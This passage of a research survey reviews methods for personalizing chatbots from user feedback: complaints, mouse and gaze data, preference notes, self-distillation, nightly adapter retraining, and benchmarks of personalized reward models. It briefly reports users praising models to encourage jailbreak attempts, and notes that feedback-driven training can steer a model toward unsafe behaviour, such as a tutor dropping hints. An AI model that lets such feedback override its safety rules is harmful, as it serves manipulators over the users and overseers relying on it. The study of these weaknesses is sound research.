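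WildReward gives the same answer the same score for every user. Its data came from many people, and with the amount of data held constant, ten times as many users produced a better model. Jin and colleagues found the same when they compared 1,268 users with ten. Conversations are thus a good source of data for the shared part of a reward model, but neither result is much evidence about learning one person's tastes.

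### Mouse movements and gaze

Some users write nothing about an answer but still spend longer reading the one they like. For their dataset, Chang and colleagues recorded where 59 crowdworkers pointed their mouse and, through a webcam, where they looked, about ten times a second. The workers chose unfamiliar topics and asked chatbots about them. In 695 of the tasks, they saw two models' answers side by side and said which they preferred.

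Reward models given only the text predicted these choices about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. A simpler model using features such as reading time and the furthest point reached was right 64% of the time. Without the gaze data it scored 63%, and without the mouse data 61%. The mouse data helped partly because people have to move the mouse into a long answer to scroll. For short answers, the model relied more on gaze.

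The 64% accuracy is probably too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the choices they later used for testing. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%. Adding the selected features to one of the text-based models raised its accuracy only from 55% to 59%. The real advantage may therefore be closer to five points than nine.

Even if the guesses are right 64% of the time, each carries only about 0.06 bits, so it would take 17 or 18 to equal one deliberate comparison. But the developers who used Cider Chat gave one rating for every 180 messages, and 180 guesses would carry about ten bits if their errors were independent and the chatbot showed two answers each time. Errors are not independent if, for example, someone always rereads confusing answers, and more data will not correct them.

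Chang and colleagues then used the predicted choices to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from the text alone raised the average score by 0.12, while using mouse data raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the webcam's estimates were noisy. Training on the workers' actual choices raised the score by only 0.11. The researchers think this is because the training gave more weight to clear preferences, and the actual choices came without a measure of confidence. Crowdworkers who judged one model's answers to 30 questions favoured the version trained with mouse and gaze data. The study shows that behaviour can replace some ratings, but it doesn't test a personalized chatbot, because the training pooled data from all the users.

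The method takes little effort from users, but this also creates a privacy problem. A website needs permission to use a webcam, but it can record mouse movements without the user noticing. The workers in the study had consented, and the researchers stored no video and anonymized the workers' identities. The researchers warn, however, that their results may encourage companies to track people without consent. Such records reveal what people lingered over as well as which answer they preferred, and users can't choose what to disclose as they can when writing a complaint.

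### Are users' complaints too noisy to use?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful, beyond the fact that the user complained. They took requests whose first answer had drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers, one from the request alone and one from the request, the old answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the complaint-guided answer won 19% of the time when the reward model was given only the original request, and still only 48% when the reward model was also given the complaint.

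They then trained two older models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 answers of one kind or the other. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for testing, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

| Model and test | Answers from the request alone | Answers guided by complaints |
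|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on users' complaints improved the model's answers to short questions but worsened its answers to the difficult requests in WildBench. Those requests usually spell out what the user wants, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. Praise was also a noisy signal, because many of the prompts that led to it in the Arena conversations were attempts to make the model break its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it.

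In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that the evaluation is at fault. They took 500 good answers and made four faulty versions of each, each with a different kind of planted error, such as swapped cause and effect. They paired each of the 2,000 faulty answers with a simulated complaint that explained the fix. Two models revised the answers with and without the complaint. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. One LLM judge checked whether each revision fixed the problem, and another compared the two revisions. The last column covers only the cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the one made without it did not.

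| Revising model | Errors | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Even a complaint that said only that the answer was wrong raised the share of planted errors the models fixed, by about three percentage points for Gemini and ten for Qwen. Without a complaint, more of the models' changes were to tone and formatting, and the judge tended to reward these changes. Judges also had trouble with errors they couldn't find themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 88% of the time when it had fixed the same error without a complaint, and 72% when it had needed one.

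The planted errors are strong evidence against the judges because the researchers knew which answer was wrong. The real complaints are much weaker evidence. A human annotator and the LLM barely agreed on whether a revision had fixed the problem, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 for planted errors. The judge that compared revisions also never saw the complaint. If a user's wishes became clear only later, preferring the other answer may have been reasonable given the original request.

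The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that automated judges often prefer answers written without the complaint, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that some of those verdicts are mistakes. But biased judging can't easily explain why the same GPT-4 judge scored complaint-trained models higher on one benchmark and lower on the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also showed that complaints contain information a capable model can't always find by itself, but they trained no models, so how to train on that information without the harm seen on WildBench remains an open question.

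RLHI depends on a reward model to filter rewrites, and that model scores them without the user's complaint as input. If it has the same weakness as these judges, it will sometimes discard a real correction because the original answer looked more polished.

### One person's taste or everyone's error

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that some valid complaints shouldn't change the answers other people get, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether addressing each real complaint would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. It classified 47.9% of the complaints as general in this sense, and the researchers used only those in their experiments. An annotator who reviewed 165 of the classifications agreed with 86% of them.

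For personalization, the discarded complaints are of most interest because they are specific to the user or the situation. If 17% of follow-ups contain a complaint, and 52% of complaints are specific in this way, then about 9% of follow-ups contain such a complaint. At the pace of the Cider developers, a user would make ten of them in about three months, but would take three years to give ten thumbs ratings. This estimate is rough because it combines different groups of users. It also counts many complaints that reveal nothing lasting about the user. For example, someone who wants a vegan recipe may be vegan or may have a vegan guest tonight.

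The two kinds of complaint need different training. A developer should correct a factual error for everyone, because a fix stored in one person's adapter leaves other users with the mistake. Putting the vegan request into pooled training would make the recipe worse for most people. RLHI reduces this risk by including the persona during training, so the model can learn to connect vegan recipes with users whose persona mentions them. If the persona doesn't mention them, the model can only learn to give vegan recipes to everybody.

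Self-distillation doesn't distinguish lasting preferences from one-off requests. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for a more formal version of a work email, and training then makes the model write more formally the next time that user needs help with one. This is convenient if the user generally prefers formal emails, but annoying if the request concerned a single recipient. They also acknowledge that the method can't separate harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. A student who answers every hint with "just tell me" gives clear and consistent feedback, so the method would train the tutor to stop giving hints.

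## Updating the model as feedback keeps arriving

A setup questionnaire can miss kinds of help that a user asks for later, and guesses based on it may be wrong or go out of date.

### How often preferences change

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks for *HorizonBench*. Each time, participants named something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated, on a seven-point scale, six of their preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later they rated the same six again. After 17.5% of the events that went ahead, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points.

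The ratings covered everyday matters such as food, daily routine and attitudes to risk, and tastes in chatbot answers may change more or less often than these. Some of the change in ratings is probably ordinary inconsistency. The estimate leaves out events that people postponed or cancelled, which could have shown how much ratings change without an event.

Users may mention such an event to a chatbot without saying what it changes. In one of the benchmark's simulated histories, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then wants direct frameworks. The chatbot must pick the most suitable of five answers, one of which fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. On average, 29.2% of the models' wrong answers matched the outdated preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Accuracy was only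 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most of the errors had other causes.

Better memory search didn't help, because a conversation about a promotion doesn't resemble a question about how to phrase advice. Li and colleagues also tested two newer models on 200 questions, giving them only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised those scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. A chatbot could get that sentence by asking the user, or by making a mistake and being corrected.

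### Asking first and correcting afterwards

Researchers at Meta and two universities built an agent that does both. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, call the method PAHF. The agent keeps a file of short notes about each user and goes through three steps for every request:

1. It looks up relevant notes. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks a question and saves the answer.
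2. It acts on the request, using the notes and any answer it has just received.
3. If the user objects, a language model checks whether the objection reveals a preference. The agent then rewrites the most similar note or, if none is close enough, adds a new one.

In the paper's example, the agent asks Kate what her favourite drink is and notes that it is Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and the agent brings Coke again. She says she prefers tea when she is sleepy, so the agent saves that exception. On the third day it brings tea, but her taste has shifted to coffee, and she corrects the agent again. The agent had no reason to ask on the third day because its notes were unambiguous.

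Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the number of mistakes under ideal conditions. Suppose a user makes T requests and changes preferences at most K times, a share γ of the requests is ambiguous, and the agent asks k questions about each ambiguous request, with m possible answers per question. The expected number of mistakes is at most

K + γ × T × m^(−k)

With 1,000 requests, three changes, 10% ambiguity and one four-way question each time, the total is 3 + 25 = 28 mistakes. An agent that ignored corrections could not detect a change, and its mistakes would grow in proportion to T. The proof assumes that users answer truthfully, that every question narrows the options as much as possible, and that one correction reveals the right action.

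In the tests, 40 simulated users asked a household robot to fetch or put away objects, and 20 asked a shopping agent to choose a product. Both agents ran on GPT-4o. After each agent had learned for a period, the researchers tested it on new requests without feedback. They then changed the users' preferences, let the agents learn again, and repeated the test. The table gives the share of requests the agents handled correctly.

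| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household test, the agent that could only ask questions ended up performing worse than one with no memory, because it relied on its old notes and rarely asked again. Most of the improvement came from corrections, while questions mainly prevented mistakes early on, before the agent had any notes. In the shopping test, scores rose after the preferences changed, even for the agent that only asked questions, perhaps because the new preferences were easier to learn.

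These users were unusually helpful. They corrected the agent's mistakes, and some said outright that their preferences had changed. By most counts, real users give feedback in a minority of their follow-up messages. PAHF discards remarks such as "thank you", but it has no way to handle mistaken corrections. Users can also say that a robot brought the wrong drink more easily than they can say what was wrong with an explanation.

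### Revising written guesses about the user

PAHF updates its notes but not the model's weights. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, September 2026) introduced HypReflect, which updates both. HypReflect builds on the self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which learns from the user's next message.

HypReflect divides a user's history into chunks. From each chunk, the model writes several hypotheses about the user and gives each a confidence from 1 to 5. For example, it might write "wants a worked example before the general rule (4)". HypReflect then compares the latest five sets of hypotheses, merges hypotheses that agree and resolves conflicts. It condenses any older sets into one. If the model instead kept one running summary and rewrote it after every chunk, an early mistake could persist and a recent remark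 could erase an older preference that still holds.

The hypotheses H then go into the prompt during training, which minimises

KL(π(y | x, H) ‖ π(y | x, H, o))

Here x is the conversation up to the answer y, and o is the user's next message. The model learns to answer from the hypotheses as it would have if it had also seen that message.

Hwang and colleagues tested three kinds of evidence: comments on writing style over 250 exchanges, personal details scattered across several conversations, and choices between flights. These are the results for the largest model they trained, Qwen3.5-9B. The win rates are against the original model, as scored by an LLM judge.

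| Method | Writing style, win rate | Personal details, win rate | Flight choices, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 41.7% |
| Self-distillation on recent history | 89.0% | 63.3% | 74.4% |
| Self-distillation with a running summary | 86.6% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| HypReflect | 90.3% | 67.7% | 76.0% |
| HypReflect with summaries | 92.1% | 69.8% | 75.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from self-distillation, but the hypotheses fairly consistently add one to seven points. Across three models and three tests, HypReflect with summaries beat plain self-distillation all nine times, while a running summary did worse six times. Plain self-distillation also lost ground late in some of the writing-style runs, as the history outgrew the space in the prompt. The simulated user in those runs commented after every answer, and 250 exchanges are too few to show what months of updates would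 do.

### A small model retrained every night

In *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026), Kongsilp followed repeated updates for much longer, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough for a phone. Each simulated day, the model attempts 30 tasks for a simulated user. A judge picks out the attempts it considers successful, and overnight an adapter trains on these "lessons" and recent ones from earlier days. Kongsilp completed 127 runs of up to a simulated year, with different types of judge.

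Four of the five experiments used WebShop, a simulated online shop. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the model's purchases match the requests in 50 tasks kept out of training. The models mostly learned to complete a purchase. Before training, they bought something in 19% of the test tasks. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, they did so in 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better. The experiments therefore test whether learning from reactions stays stable, but provide little evidence about whether it captures a person's taste.

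In the first experiment, the simulated users reacted plainly to each result.

| Judge | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after reading the user's words | 23 |
| No training | 14 |

Models that judged their own work improved quickly and then got worse. The two self-judging groups averaged 55 and 45 on day 7, and every run in both groups had fallen by day 14. Five more runs, in which the model judged itself after reading the user's words, continued for a year. They peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, were back at their starting level by day 14, and ended the year at an average of 5, with three of the five at zero. A run that learned from true outcomes scored 61 at the end of its year. The comparison is not exact, because only the runs without access to the true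 outcome could retry failed tasks and train on the retries. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, including some meant to protect earlier learning, and performance declined with all four.

#### Thanks for a failed attempt

Kongsilp then used a separate small model for this job. It receives the request and the user's reaction, but never the result, and outputs yes, no or unclear. It stays fixed during a run so that the model in training can't influence its own grades. When users reacted plainly, the first version of this filter kept four of five runs between 34 and 59 on day 14, but the fifth scored 6.

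The next experiment used more realistic users, who might complain politely, give a vague reply, move on without comment or give up graciously. One user asked for loafers, and when the model bought nothing, replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second version of the filter gave this exchange its top score, with 92% confidence, so the model trained on the failed attempt. Three of the five runs trained on one to three such failures on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 the next day, and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

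The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also recognised fewer genuine acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. In new runs, four out of five scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached by runs trained on true outcomes. The fifth had learned from a single give-up on the first night and stayed at zero.

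The four good runs then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. By then they did no better than models that judged themselves. Only 2% to 10% of their lessons came from failed attempts, but they collected just two lessons a day, while the runs that used true outcomes collected about 20.

The experiments don't prove the obvious explanation, a shortage of lessons. The first filter's runs had even fewer lessons and kept their gains, although they lasted only 14 days. Repetition may be part of the problem. The nightly training replays roughly the last 40 to 50 lessons, so at two lessons a day, each one stays in training for about three weeks, compared with about two days at 20 a day. To settle the question, Kongsilp suggests training on true outcomes but limiting them to two lessons a day.

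#### When the user can't see the result

In the fifth experiment, the model worked in customer service for an airline and a retailer, with Gemini 3 Flash playing the customers. Unlike the shoppers, who knew what the model had bought, these customers couldn't see the database where the result was recorded. One asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights, thanked it and left, although the agent hadn't completed the task. The filter correctly classified such thanks as satisfaction, but 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures.

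Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that the 1.7-billion-parameter model completed fell from 23% to 4%. When the model was trained on true outcomes, the share still fell, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of the correct lessons in that training came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Narrowing towards airline tasks is a plausible explanation for the overall decline, but it still needs a proper trial because there were only three runs per condition and the tests were small.

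### Clean lessons or enough lessons

Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, the runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures. The first night is better evidence because all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used one of the filters, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. A single bad lesson can make up most of a night's training when there are only a few lessons.

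A filter strict enough to keep out bad lessons also lets through few good ones, and there would probably be even fewer with real users. Kongsilp's realistic users praised or accepted 60% of purchases that were exactly right, but in WildChat only 1% to 2% of follow-up messages contained praise. At 30 tasks a day, with one follow-up each, a filter that required praise would collect one lesson every two or three days. Complaints are far more common, and methods such as self-distillation can learn from them directly, but misreading a complaint also does harm.

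Pooling solves the shortage for skills that everybody needs, since thousands of users can supply the lessons and a developer can check many of them against real outcomes. One person's tastes have to be learned from that person's own feedback. Hidden results matter less there because the user's opinion is the outcome, and people can tell whether an answer was too long even if they can't tell whether it was correct. This favours training shared skills centrally on checked results, and using individual reactions only for style and similar preferences.

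It also favours storing those preferences as notes. A user can correct a wrong note in one message, while the runs that collapsed after a bad first night never recovered. However, PAHF's notes have not been tested with polite or misleading users, so they may have problems of their own. A developer who retrains an adapter every night could test it each morning on fixed tasks and restore the previous version if the score drops. This would have caught the first-night collapses, though a test of skills can't detect when the model has misjudged a user's taste.

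### What survives when the provider replaces the model

All this learning may be lost when the underlying model is replaced. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple changed its on-device language model at least three times in about a year up to June 2026. An adapter fits particular weights, which a new model may not have. The change from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, for example, cut the number of layers from 28 to 24, replaced three quarters of the attention layers with a different kind, and enlarged the vocabulary from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000.

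Chen and colleagues measured the loss on a task where the model predicts which of 15 tags a user would give a film. In that upgrade, falling back on a new adapter with no personal training lowered accuracy by an average of 15.4 points across the 19 users, and by 12.1 points in a larger upgrade. A third update kept the same architecture, so the old adapter still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points and the model got 23% of its previously correct answers wrong. *ReLoRA* (2026) likewise found that an old adapter's performance on an updated model depends on what the update changed. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes converting adapter weights for a new model without any training data, but one published conversion method performed poorly when Chen and colleagues tried it.

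Retraining on the user's original choices worked best, with accuracy slightly above the old model's in both Qwen upgrades, but a provider can do this only if it has kept those choices. Heirloom works without them. Before the phone deletes the old model, that model predicts tags for the films in the user's history, and a new adapter learns to reproduce the predictions. Accuracy stayed at its old level and was within 1.7 points of full retraining. One transfer took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery. The new adapter also reproduces the old one's errors about the user.

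Written descriptions are easier to move between models, because any language model can read them. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* that the preference summaries their model writes also work with other model families. When Hwang and colleagues gave HypReflect's final hypotheses to the original, untrained models, accuracy on flight choices rose by 8 to 14 points, between a quarter and two thirds of the gain from full training. Each model received hypotheses from its own trained version, so this didn't test switching models, but it gives some idea of how much of the gain the text provides without the trained weights. Part of the remaining gain comes from general skill at the task, which a provider could restore by training on pooled data.

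| Part of the user's record | After the model is replaced |
|---|---|
| Comparisons and corrections | Usable as training data, if the provider kept them |
| Written persona, notes or hypotheses | Usable at once in the prompt |
| Weights on a separate reward model, as in PReF | Usable for as long as the provider keeps that reward model |
| A vector that the chatbot reads, as in P-RLHF | Needs new training |
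| An adapter | Needs new training, or a transfer while the old model still runs |

Comparisons are the most flexible of these, since a provider can use them to train an adapter, fit a vector or write a persona for any future model. But they become outdated, because they record choices between an older chatbot's answers and the person's tastes may have changed since. A provider should therefore store the date of each comparison and give recent ones more weight. Comparisons also record in detail what a person asked and liked, so keeping them indefinitely conflicts with the principle of storing no more personal data than necessary. A provider that deletes them has to transfer what the adapter learned to the new model before switching the old one off.

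## How well personalized models predict and satisfy chat users

A record of a user's preferences is useful only if it leads to answers that user likes better. Researchers test this by measuring how accurately a reward model predicts choices kept out of its training data, by having an LLM judge compare personalized answers with ordinary ones, or by asking the user which answer is better.

Researchers measure prediction accuracy on choices people have already made, so they can test any number of reward models on the same data. But a model that predicts choices between old answers may still work poorly for training a chatbot. LLM judges can compare the chatbot's new answers, but they can only estimate what the user would like, and they often rate a polished answer above one that fixes the user's complaint. Asking the user gives a direct answer but costs the most.

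Which chatbot people appear to prefer depends on how researchers measure preference. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues recorded people's ratings and rankings of four chatbots, the price they would pay for each, and their behaviour during the chats. The chatbot people rated highest was also the one they would pay most for 72% of the time. Stated preferences matched behaviour, such as which chatbot people wrote to first, about 30% to 39% of the time.

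### The main datasets

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations from 1,500 people, collected in late 2023. Participants first described their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then wrote their own opening prompts and rated answers from up to four language models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at each turn. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, so people probably disagreed more than they would in everyday use. The sample leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone spoke English. The researchers also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so PRISM contains little evidence about length, the simplest thing to personalize.

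PersonalLLM contains no people. Zollo and colleagues collected eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts and built simulated users from ten existing reward models. Each user's score for an answer is a weighted average of the ten models' scores, with randomly drawn weights:

r_user(x, y) = w₁ RM₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀ RM₁₀(x, y)

A majority of these users preferred the same answer for only about half of the prompts. When the researchers instead used a reward model to score answers on behalf of 1,000 described personas, a majority agreed for close to 90% of prompts. The researchers wanted simulated users with varied preferences and do not claim that these users resemble real people.

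| Dataset | Whose preferences | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real people with about six conversations each | Whether a method works with the little data real users supply |
| Reddit TL;DR | Real annotators with thousands of judgments each | What plentiful data about one person adds, on one narrow task |
| PersonalLLM | Mixtures of reward models | Whether a method can learn varied but perfectly consistent tastes |
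| Personalized Soups | Opposing styles, with choices supplied by GPT-4 | Whether a method can serve people who want opposite things |

### How much personalization could gain

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that two things limit how much personalization can improve predictions. A shared reward model already predicts some of each user's choices, and no model can predict the choices that a user would make differently on another day. In the earlier example of concise and detailed answers, those limits were 58% and 90%, which left 32 points to gain.

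To estimate how much personalization could improve predictions in each dataset, Dong and colleagues took a majority vote on every pair of answers and checked how often it matched each user's choice. The vote matched 51% to 59% of the time in Personalized Soups. In PersonalLLM, it matched one user's choices 93% of the time and another's only 33%. It matched the five busiest Reddit annotators 81% to 87% of the time. Dong and colleagues think people probably choose consistently no more than 90% of the time, which would leave three to nine percentage points for personalization to gain on Reddit.

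Real people may be less consistent than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight.

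If two independent judgments by the same person agree 68% of the time, a perfect model could predict between 68% and 80% of that person's choices. The limit is 80% if people pick their usual favourite 80% of the time in every pair, which gives 68% agreement (0.8² + 0.2²). It is 68% if they are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest. P-GenRM's best scores on real people's choices were 68% and 76%, so it may already be fairly close to the limit, although the data came from different people.

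### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight reward models, including an existing model and a shared one that don't personalize. All but one of the eight were built on Llama-2-7B or its representations of text. The table gives each method's accuracy with the most training data.

| Method | Personalized Soups | PersonalLLM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no new training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
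| Shared model trained on pooled choices | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User's similar past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| User's ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Group preference optimization (GPO) | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Reward model with a P-RLHF user vector | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The paper reports a difference of up to 36% between methods, roughly the gap between the best and worst results on Personalized Soups. Where the Reddit annotators mostly agreed, the best personalized model beat the shared one by only four points. That model was also far less accurate than the majority vote, even allowing for each annotator's own vote counting towards the majority. A better model of the annotators' shared preferences could therefore have improved accuracy more than personalization did.

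Separate models did well on the simulated datasets because the largest training sets contained at least 7,000 comparisons per user, more than almost anyone would give a chatbot. With the smallest Reddit training set, separate models scored 56%, three percentage points below the shared model.

The averages hide large differences between users. In one breakdown of PersonalLLM, the shared model was 35% accurate for the user who disagreed most with the majority, while a separate model was 71% accurate. The P-RLHF vector had the best average accuracy but reached only 57% for that user. VPL's accuracy matched the shared model's to two decimal places for all eight users. VPL may have stopped using its hidden vector, the failure that Kim and Kim found, or the table may contain a copying error.

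Dong and colleagues then tested how quickly the methods adapt to new PersonalLLM users. GPO did best. It adds a small network that learns from earlier users how to predict someone's choices from a few examples.

| Approach | 30 comparisons | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no adaptation | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Model of the most similar existing user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Shared model, trained further on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
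| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

With 30 comparisons, GPO nearly matched a separate model trained on the full dataset, which scored 85%. A new user could make that many comparisons in 15 minutes, but the new users in this test were simulated and perfectly consistent. GPO did worse than the shared model on Reddit and no better than guessing on Personalized Soups, so its success may not carry over to real people.

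### The personalization tax

Training a reward model on one person's tastes could make it worse at judging everything else. Dong and colleagues call this loss the personalization tax and report that it reached 20% on tests of safety and reasoning. They measured it with RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. The results were worst for models trained on Personalized Soups:

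| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Separate model for each user | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Shared model | 70% | 58% | 65% |

The separate models lost 10 points on safety, seven on reasoning and 20 on ordinary chat. The shared model lost more on all three, even though it wasn't personalized. With PersonalLLM, the shared model also lost more on safety, falling from 92% to 83%, while the separate models fell to 88%. On Reddit, the separate models lost nothing.

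The loss therefore seems to come from further training on these comparisons, whether or not the model is personalized. The shared model may have lost more because it was trained on contradictory choices. A developer should still test safety after any such training, but these results don't show that giving each user a separate reward model makes the loss worse. Dong and colleagues didn't train any chatbots, so they did not measure how much the loss would affect a chatbot's replies.

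### Personalized RewardBench

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate personal preference from general quality. They used 2,830 questions, each from a different person and paired with a list of what that person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet these requirements and another to avoid them. Human annotators then rated how well the answers met the requirements on a scale from 1 to 5. The first kind averaged at least 4.8 and the second less than 1.5.

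The best accuracy was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on questions about lifestyle and personal development. It scored 75.5% on society and culture and 72.4% on arts and entertainment. The reward models were given only the question and the two answers, not any information about the user, so these scores measure how well a model can infer a stranger's requirements from the question. When given the actual requirements, Gemini was right 98% to 99% of the time.

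Ma and colleagues say the guesses were better than chance because many personal requirements are things almost anyone would want. Differences in quality and style may also have helped. On society and culture, annotators rated the helpfulness of the preferred answers at 4.97 and the rejected ones at 4.30. Simple classifiers that used only style features, such as sentence length and the frequency of common words, were right 61% to 65% of the time.

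Adding the user's past questions to the prompt generally made the reward models less accurate. Accuracy improved when another model first turned these questions into a list of likely requirements, and it was often higher than with no history.

The researchers also tested whether reward models that score higher on the benchmark produce better chatbots. They used six reward models to guide a language model with only 0.5 billion parameters, either by picking the best of 16 drafts or by training it with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. An LLM judge then checked the answers against each user's requirements. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the judge's results was 0.26 for picking drafts and 0.37 for PPO. An earlier benchmark based on PRISM and Chatbot Arena had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. With six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be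 statistically significant, and none of these did.

The benchmark identified the best reward model, but the model with the lowest accuracy, InternLM2-1.8B, came second at improving the policy in both tests. PPO with two of the other reward models made the policy worse, possibly because the researchers had set the penalty for drifting from the reference model to zero. The benchmark may be useful for choosing a reward model, but this experiment is too small to establish that.

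### What real people choose

Predicting the choices of real users is much harder than the results on simulated users suggest. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested a method on 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 people from PRISM. The method has a language model suggest reasons for a user's past choices, keeps the reasoning that helps predict other choices, and uses it to write a persona and select examples. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on the Arena data and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. On PRISM, selected examples without the persona did slightly better, at 57.8%, and a running list of facts about the user, modeled on ChatGPT's memory, made no difference. The researchers kept only pairs on which LLM judges disagreed, so accuracy on ordinary pairs would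 probably be higher.

PRISM-X tested chatbots on the people whose feedback had trained them. Participants compared the first answers from four chatbots and chose the one with personal vectors 31.8% of the time, the one trained on pooled preferences 28.5%, the original model 22.0%, and the one with a persona in its prompt 17.7%. Among those who chose one of the two trained chatbots, 53% picked the personalized one. They were willing to pay only ten cents a week more for it. On most measures, the difference between these two chatbots was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

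Outdated preferences are not an obvious explanation, since 92% of participants said the instructions they had written two years earlier still reflected what they wanted. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training may already capture some personal differences, because people with different tastes also ask about different things. PReF's 67% win rate was against a default answer, so it doesn't measure how much personalization adds to pooled training.

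Commercial chatbots mostly personalize through memory, and a study of people's own memories found no consistent benefit. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used ChatGPT to compile a profile of themselves and a list of their recent questions. They then compared answers that the same model had written with and without relevant parts of that profile. These are the results when the model had instructions to use memories where appropriate:

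| Model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 60% | 10% |

Memories helped with two of the three models, so the lack of an overall benefit depends heavily on the third, Gemini. Across all three, telling the models to use memories as much as possible made the results worse. People then preferred the answer without memories 49% of the time and the one with them 35%. For each person, the researchers picked the 15 questions on which memories changed the answer most, so the effect on everyday questions would probably be smaller.

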